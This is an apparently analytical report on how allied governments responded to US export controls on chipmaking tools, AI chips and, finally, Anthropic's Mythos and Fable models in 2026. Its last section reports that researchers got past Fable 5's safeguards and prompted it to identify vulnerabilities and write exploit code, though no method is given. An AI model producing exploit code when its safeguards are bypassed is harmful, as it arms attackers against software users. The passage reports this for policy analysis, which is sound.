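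The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) requires the Commerce and State departments to begin talks with allied suppliers on the day it becomes law. They then have 150 days, with one possible extension, to certify for each ally either that it has adopted controls with the same practical effect as the act's, or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially harm American security.

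If talks with an ally fail, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself. It must claim jurisdiction over that ally's machines, either directly or through their American components, and prohibit shipments to the Chinese factories covered by the bill. It must also require licences for servicing, which includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice, and follow a policy of denying those licences. Critics could therefore call the licence requirement a servicing ban.

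The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is gentler in some respects.

| Provision | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing by companies from allies that do not comply | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with no explicit policy of denial |
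| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The House text also suggests removing existing licence exemptions for allied suppliers, which would withdraw the concession of December 2024. BIS would have to send "is-informed" letters to the heads of the allied equipment makers. An ally could later escape the American controls by adopting equivalent controls, but officials would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

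Both versions already protect some allied interests. Their countrywide controls exclude existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere, which would help Samsung and SK Hynix. The Senate bill calls an agreement reached with "positive incentives" the best path, and officials would have to brief Congress on such incentives, but neither version funds them.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors' main concern is leakage. According to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would stop adversaries from buying chokepoint tools they cannot build themselves, whether from the United States or its partners, and would close loopholes for servicing and for particular companies. An investigation by John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, found that China's state-owned enterprises bought $26.2 billion of equipment from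 five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024, up from $9.5 billion two years earlier. China thus kept buying on a large scale under the existing controls. The figures combine American and allied sales, so they do not measure how much business the allies took from American companies.

The fairness argument is about those lost sales. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, objects that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools containing advanced American technology in China, while American toolmakers cannot. If a Chinese factory replaces an American tool with an equally good Japanese one, an American company loses the sale and China is not slowed down. CoCom's members faced the same problem when one country restricted exports of a machine that another still sold.

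Supporters can also point out that voluntary agreement is slow. Eleven months passed between the American rules of October 2022 and the first Dutch controls on DUV machines, and the Dutch took another year to list the two older models. Allen and Goldston estimate that adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Chinese companies can use such delays to stockpile machines. A legal deadline would prevent an ally from prolonging talks while its companies keep selling.

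### The Dutch case

The Dutch government objects mainly to how the controls would be imposed. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the cabinet opposed unilateral and extraterritorial measures that undermined Dutch sovereignty, especially on national security, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). He had said more bluntly elsewhere that the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*.

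Šefčovič also claimed that there was "no leakage". This may be true of illegal sales, but the sponsors mostly object to sales that European law allows. The Dutch reply that many of those sales should remain legal. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went too far because it also covered technology that could not make AI chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs new DUV machines to expand that production.

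The Dutch also worry that a ban would help Chinese competitors. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions would push China to develop rival machines faster. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. Their share grew while ASML could still sell many of its machines there, so continued access does not prevent substitution. A ban could still speed up substitution by forcing Chinese factories to buy domestic tools they would otherwise reject, and ASML would lose revenue that helps fund its research. A lithography specialist writing under a pseudonym warns that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese competitor could also obtain them and take them apart.

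*ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investment article, reports that Sjoerdsma also objects that Washington lets American companies sell advanced AI chips to China while demanding more restraint from allies. European governments made a similar complaint about American grain sales during the pipeline dispute. The argument will be weaker if Congress also passes the tighter limits on chip sales it was considering in December.

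### What ASML could lose

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China differ widely, partly because they cover different years.

| Period and measure | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, equipment sales | About 15% | Hindustan Times |
| 2024, equipment sales | 40% | Hindustan Times |
| 2025, described as revenue | 33% | IO+ |
| 2025, total net sales | 29.1% | Zhang |
| January to September 2026, revenue | 19% | Hindustan Times |
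| 2026, company forecast for total net sales | About 20% | Zhang |

Zhang, a reporter for The Epoch Times, gives one figure for last year's result and another for this year's forecast. The 33 per cent figure for 2025 probably counts only machine sales, because China's share of those was higher than its share of total sales, which include services. ASML's total revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, so the gap between 29.1 and 33 per cent would be almost €1.3 billion.

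IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, nearly all of ASML's Chinese business in 2025. Dassen estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. The lost revenue would equal nearly three-quarters of the share ASML expects from China in 2026. Services bring in only about a quarter of ASML's revenue worldwide, so his estimate presumably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them.

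### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government took its objections to Congress and the administration. In a reply to parliament on 15 June, Sjoerdsma said he shared the security concerns but preferred to judge licence applications individually. Later that month he visited Washington, the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time. He seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

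The campaign became more public in November, as the sponsors tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). He said the Netherlands would always make its own decisions on export controls.

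Berendsen also used the Beijing visit to raise China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, and the joint declaration from his talks did not mention the MATCH Act. Even so, the setting was awkward, because he was criticising the bill in the Chinese capital and its sponsors say that allied sales help China. The Dutch also had reason to reassure China. In April, it had issued regulations that let it fine companies and freeze their assets if they helped carry out foreign laws that it considered improperly extraterritorial, so ASML could face Chinese penalties for obeying US law.

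In Brussels on 30 November, Sjoerdsma said he felt supported by large EU countries and by Šefčovič, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). France gave the clearest public backing. Its trade minister said all EU instruments remained available, though France would not react impulsively, and President Emmanuel Macron called for solidarity with member states under economic pressure.

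Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's key suppliers, could also fall under the new rules, as UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным* points out. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the bill, but the German government has been much less prominent in the dispute than the Dutch or French governments. Japan does not appear to have campaigned publicly either, although Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japan may be lobbying privately, or hoping to benefit from Dutch resistance without sharing the political consequences.

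In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes the letter as an unusually coordinated intervention. The members argued that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, and they called the bill coercive and economically harmful. The cabinet then sent its own letter, and Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

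### The defence bill

The letters came very late. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers involved to approve including the MATCH Act in the defence authorisation act for 2027, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet published the final package, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for the past half century, so inclusion made enactment much more likely.

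Support for the bill had grown after press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. The reports did not involve the Dutch, but they left the Dutch arguing against controls when Congress was especially suspicious of technology sales to China.

They did have American allies. In October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the chip-equipment association SEMI urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments. The White House reportedly asked for a narrower MATCH Act that would spare equipment for older chips. Putnam expected this kind of domestic division to help a foreign government. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had succeeded in getting another chip-control measure removed from the defence bill. But in 2026, Eastland's sources said that the MATCH Act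 and two related bills had undergone only minimal changes.

In the only reported concession, allied companies would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so. Sjoerdsma said this did not change the Dutch position, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. The right to apply for a licence is worth little if officials refuse most applications. Under the compromise, the United States would also still claim the authority to decide what Dutch engineers may do in China.

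The Dutch campaign cannot be credited with the whole of this concession. In April, the House committee had already dropped the explicit policy of denial for servicing, so the December compromise may just have followed the House text. Dutch objections could have contributed to the April changes, but American equipment makers also wanted softer terms and had more direct access to the committee. On the available evidence, the Dutch obtained at most softer terms on servicing, and nothing on new sales or jurisdiction.

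### Leverage or target

ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch government real influence between 2022 and 2024. The United States negotiated, even though it could have used the American components in ASML's machines as grounds to impose controls from the start. It accepted a narrower Dutch rule than it wanted in 2023 and left licensing to the Dutch in 2024. But the list of machines that ASML could not freely sell to China grew at each stage. The Dutch influenced the timing of the controls and who administered them more than the direction of American policy.

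ASML's monopoly also made the Netherlands a target of US pressure. If several countries made immersion machines of the same quality, pressing the Dutch government alone would achieve little. Because ASML makes most of them, Dutch cooperation matters more to US policy than that of almost any other ally. After each round of controls, Chinese factories learned to make better chips with the machines that remained legal. This made those machines more valuable and gave the US government a reason to ask for further restrictions.

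The Dutch lack a threat that they could carry out without much harm to themselves. Jetten declined to say whether the government would use ASML's position as leverage but ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all depend on ASML's machines, but withholding the machines from them would hurt ASML far more than losing China would. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States together provide about 63 per cent of its revenue, based on figures in *ASML Aktie*. Washington could also retaliate by cutting off American components, including the light sources that ASML builds in San Diego. The Dutch can resist much more easily by licensing ASML's sales to China, and the MATCH Act is designed to end those sales.

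The act would weaken the Dutch position by making American controls almost certain if talks fail. In the earlier invented example, raising the chance of imposition from 50% to 100% cut the ally's payment from 30 to 15. But the act would also restrict what American negotiators could accept. Amuse on X imagines Jetten offering to stop servicing ASML's most capable machines at several advanced Chinese factories in return for case-by-case licences at older ones. A president might prefer that deal because it would take effect sooner, but he could accept it only if the Dutch measures met the act's test of equivalence.

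For this reason, Dutch efforts would probably move from Congress to the administration if the bill passed. Sjoerdsma has already said that the Dutch government would try to stop the act from taking effect, and he wants a joint European response, which could use the EU's Blocking Statute. Officials in Washington would still decide whether to certify that diplomacy had failed and how readily to grant servicing licences. The Hague could bargain over those decisions, but Dutch companies would need American permission for work that until now had needed only Dutch approval.

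## Offering investment and alignment: access to AI chips

A government that only buys AI chips has nothing like ASML's machines to withhold, but it can offer the United States money, land and electricity for data centres, or a harder line on China. Such offers have won a few governments permission to buy hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is less clear that they have changed American rules.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

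The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Companies generally had to comply from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
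|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
| Most other states | Among them Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national quota, with some ways to exceed it |
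| Arms-embargoed states and Macau | Among them China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

BIS set the quotas in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800 units. Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million units through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

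Companies could exceed the quota in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards it. A company from the United States or a favoured partner could apply for a "universal" authorisation, a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explained. A company with this approval had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other country. Companies from the middle group could apply for a "national" authorisation for particular locations. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, so the rule offered chips in return for alignment.

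The rule also controlled model weights, because limits on chips would achieve less if anyone could copy a finished model to a computer abroad. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Companies from the United States and the favoured partners could still store these weights in partner countries without a licence.

Ten EU members were in the top group and 17 were not. The EU is a single market, but a German company that sent controlled chips on to Poland would have been re-exporting them under American law and might have needed a licence. The groups did not match defence spending either. Poland spent the largest share of national income on defence of any NATO member but was in a lower group than Spain, which spent the smallest.

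On the day of publication, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was a close security partner and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers also protested. Switzerland, whose national supercomputer runs on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, raised the matter with American officials. None of these governments threatened to retaliate.

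### Why Washington dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly, it said, because the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The Commission and the Polish government had made much the same complaint in January, so they had some grounds for claiming success.

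American companies had also been arguing against the rule, and they had more money at stake and better access to the White House than the allies did. Nvidia and Oracle attacked it when it came out. In February Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the quotas, naming Poland and Switzerland among the countries affected. It warned that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to China. In April seven Republican senators called for the rule to be withdrawn. Companies and allies wanted the same thing for similar reasons, so we cannot tell from their arguments alone whose pressure mattered.

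The change of president probably mattered more than either. Biden's officials had given companies 120 days to comply, which left the decision to a successor who had promised to undo much of their AI policy. In late April Reuters reported that the new administration was considering replacing the three groups with agreements between Washington and individual governments, partly to gain leverage in trade talks. This suggests that the administration did not simply want to free trade in chips or give way to allies, since it would then have had little reason to make each government bargain separately.

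Fear of Chinese competition also played a part. On the day it abandoned the rule, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and would sell most of them in China. Poland and Switzerland therefore had no large Chinese supply to switch to that year. If the possibility that they would switch influenced Washington, it was because of what Huawei might sell later.

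The way BIS granted relief is the best evidence against the idea that allied pressure caused the reversal. Every country in the middle group escaped the quotas at once, including those that had said nothing in public. Washington did not first move Poland or Switzerland into the top group, as it might have done if it were responding to their complaints. The new administration and the chip industry are enough to explain the reversal. Allied protests gave officials another argument for a decision they already favoured.

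### The Gulf agreements

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS dropped the rule. Even without the quotas, chip exports to the Gulf states still required licenses, because the United States had extended its chip restrictions to the Middle East in 2023. The Gulf states had already begun to bargain over their ties to China. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

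In 2025 these governments also pledged very large sums of money. The table compares what each government pledged with what it received. The first two columns draw on announcements and press reports from 2025, and the third draws on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

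| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion | An economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion |
| Chips promised | Up to 500,000 a year, about a fifth of them for G42 | Several hundred thousand over five years, under a deal between Nvidia and the state-owned company Humain | Up to 300,000 through 2028: 100,000 for the national company QAI and 200,000 for American operators |
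| Conditions | Finance American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates; prevent diversion | Security and reporting requirements | Controls on physical and remote access; identity checks on customers |
| First licences for the national company | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, November 2025 | None announced with the deal |

Licences were slow to follow the promises. G42 waited six months for permission to buy about a third of its annual share, and American companies got licences to ship chips to the Emirates before it did. Press reports said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted Emirati investments settled before he approved the chips. In November 2025 Microsoft gave one of the few figures for chips in place, saying it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates under earlier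 licences, or about 6,800 H100s.

The investment pledges are even harder to verify. Qatar's $1.2 trillion pledge is more than five times the country's annual output, and such totals usually include purchases and private contracts that would have gone ahead anyway. Licensing chip exports in stages protects the United States if the money does not arrive. Once a Gulf government has financed a data centre in Texas, its only similar protection is to refuse to finance the next one.

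Money influenced how many chips the Gulf states could buy, and probably how soon. But American officials also had other reasons to approve the sales. They wanted the region to build on American technology rather than Huawei's, and American companies would operate four-fifths of the capacity promised to the Emirates and two-thirds of that promised to Qatar. The Gulf governments' largest gain was the share reserved for their national companies, which the United States had the most reason to refuse.

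After May 2025, Polish companies could buy the same chips without a licence, a pledge or an inspection. The Gulf states offered investment and alignment to overcome American suspicion about their ties to China, but still faced more conditions than Poland, an ally that had made no such offer.

### The rule of November 2026

Dropping the Diffusion Rule left Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips able to rent them over the internet from foreign data centres. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of the year, with three-quarters of that share coming from South-East Asia. The press reports about Nvidia's chief executive added to the pressure, because the businesswoman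 in them had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

BIS responded on 16 November with an interim rule that took effect three days later. Its main control requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China (National Law Review, 2026). Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS can restrict the rental without treating remote use as an export.

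The threshold is easier to picture in H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

This is close to TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Each of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about 36,000 units, so about 333 of them reach the same total. The limit applies across linked sites. If an operator rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in a connected data centre in Poland, the total is about 12.7 million units and the exporter needs a licence.

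A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the 2025 rule began to control model weights. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can still run a sizeable service or train smaller models.

Exporters must check who a data centre's customers are. If the operator will not say, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already installed can become subject to the control if the operator later takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Projects in Europe with ordinary customers can continue to buy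 American chips.

The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in these countries, unless the customer has an American parent company, in which case they only file monthly reports. When reviewing applications, officials consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with BIS. The United States may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, limit their access to other semiconductors or downgrade their export-control status, as Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reported.

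The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and the control on model weights, which had stayed in the regulations without being enforced. The old quotas had treated 17 EU members as second-class partners, but the new restrictions named none of them. This left Poland better off than in January 2025, though the change came nearly two years after its protests.

### How the five governments responded

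None of the five governments resisted openly. The list included Thailand and Singapore despite their ties to the United States. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Singapore hosts American warships and had joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

Singapore offered the most. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could help American officials check companies in the country. He added that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The same article cites figures from 2025 in which Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but used only 1 per cent of the chips. A week later Wong went further and spoke of working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to CNA's *US says Singapore can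 shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. This was a considerable concession from a government that does not itself enforce other countries' export controls.

In return Singapore received praise and a promise of more talks, but it remained on the list. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler on 17 November, and they agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access". On 1 December Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that trustworthy buyers would keep their access and that Washington wanted Singapore to set the standard for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

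Malaysia had begun to tighten its rules before the American announcement. In July it added requirements for exporting or transshipping advanced American chips, and on 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose how many they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The American announcement still covered Malaysia, and Johari then told companies that they had to follow American rules if they wanted American chips. He also asked Washington to explain what those rules required.

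Malaysia's position was weak partly because it lacked information. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, and he asked the United States for a list of the buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Because Malaysia depended on Washington for the names of importers in its own country, it could hardly dispute the American estimate of how many chips go missing. It also had much to lose, since data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

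The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) reports that Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, maintained that her country's use of the chips broke no international law and described Indonesia as both non-aligned and a friend of the United States. Later in November she set out three steps: agreeing a common position among ministries, asking data centres to check their customers, and opening talks with Washington. Days before the rule, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that American policy was unlikely to affect his country, according to 聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*. His vice minister for commerce soon promised to act against companies that re-exported chips and said that Thailand would have to talk to the Americans to make sure supplies arrived.

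Brazil came closest to challenging the restrictions. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that President Lula's government considered contesting or negotiating over them, but that officials showed little alarm and acknowledged how much control the United States has over the chip supply. Brazil's software association complained that local companies would have to wait for licences while subsidiaries of American cloud providers would not. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reported that governments and companies could request changes until 19 January 2027.

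By early December none of the five had won a change to the rule, and the immediate situation had worsened for some of their companies. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026) relayed a late-November Financial Times report that Nvidia had stopped authorising server shipments to the four Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. Cooperation may still help companies get individual licences, because officials take it into account when they review applications. Such licences would be valuable to Singapore's companies, but other countries' companies would still face the same rule.

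The five governments may also have been talking to the wrong officials. The rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026). Teo negotiated with Commerce. Helberg, who praised Singapore warmly, speaks for the State Department and referred questions about export controls to Commerce.

Qatar's agreement came a week after the rule, on 23 November. Payment may not explain Qatar's success, because Qatar already needed licences and had been negotiating since at least 2025, while the five countries had just lost licence-free access after reports of smuggling. Offering sites for data centres was also becoming a less reliable way to win access to chips. Three days before the Qatar announcement, Trump had threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy*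 (2026). An Indonesian official could reasonably wonder whether Washington wanted American data centres overseas.

### Chip sales to China

The United States was deciding how many AI chips to sell to China while it asked other countries to keep them from China. The controls of October 2022 stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips there, so Nvidia designed slower versions just below the limits. BIS restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia then made another, the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

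In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for such chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, well under that rule's limit of 21,000. From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee data in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. That is three times the number Qatar was promised for the whole period to 2028, although approved chips are not necessarily delivered and these are not the newest ones.

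Allied governments do not appear to have had any say in these decisions. Nvidia lobbied for the sales, and Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to talks with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. The terms of the January rule suggest that officials had American customers' interests in mind. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and China may receive no more than half the volume of a chip that American customers receive, but allied buyers have no comparable protection.

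Taiwan and South Korea had little reason to complain about Nvidia's sales to China, because their companies make the chips and much of their memory and earn money from the sales. Their silence therefore does not show that Washington would have ignored their objections. The Dutch did object, but they used the sales to argue for lighter controls on ASML rather than to try to stop the sales.

Washington and Beijing can also bargain over other countries' access to chips. The November rule came out as Trump was leaving for talks with President Xi Jinping, and CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the broker eToro, thought it could give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip". If Trump relaxed the limits on remote use in a deal with Xi, data centres in Malaysia and Singapore would regain their largest customers, even though their governments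 had won nothing from Washington.

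## Appeals from leaders: the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models

Users of Anthropic's newest models lost access to them on 12 June 2026. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can end customers' access within hours, whereas a data centre in Malaysia can keep running the chips it has already bought, whatever Washington decides next. Allied governments had no time to put together an offer of investment and controlled nothing that Washington needed that week, so their leaders appealed directly to the Trump administration.

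### Mythos, Fable and the order of 2 June

At first Anthropic itself decided who could use its most capable model, Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April it gave access only to organisations in the Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By June the programme included health, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Early that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic also offered access to the European Union, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

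On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most powerful models. A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify. The order gave allied governments no role and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft had reportedly set the examination period at 90 days, until companies lobbied against it.

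Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, long before the framework was due. The two products share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Accounts conflict on what the government thought of this release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both could be true if one office cleared the release and another objected later.

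### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as NewsTimes (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. A legal commentary on Mondaq puts the deadline at 90 minutes. If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, they ended at 11.51 p.m. in London and 12.51 a.m. on Saturday in Brussels, which left allied ministers no realistic chance to intervene.

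Late that night Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

The shutdown may have been what officials wanted. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relayed reports that officials had originally meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while they were assessed, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. Export-control law gave the Commerce Department an argument for restricting foreigners' use of a model, but no obvious power to recall it from American customers. On this reading, allied users lost access because a rule about foreigners was the quickest tool officials had.

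### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's lawyers describe on Mondaq. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS send an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

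The first provision covers "technology", which the act defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. The design files for a controlled turbine easily fit this definition. An AI model fits only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one. The act also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had complied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

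The military-intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, yet the letter also stopped a bank in Tokyo or a hospital in Toronto from using the models. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on that basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also calls the letter's breadth unprecedented. The department's claim that remote use of a model is an export was also disputed.

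Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The suit did little to help allies, because lawsuits take months and Anthropic had removed the models in an evening. Anthropic could also have sued but chose to negotiate.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable 5 was open to the public and shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, so anyone who fully defeated its safeguards would have had Mythos 5's abilities. Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models or obtain them by diversion.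 The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

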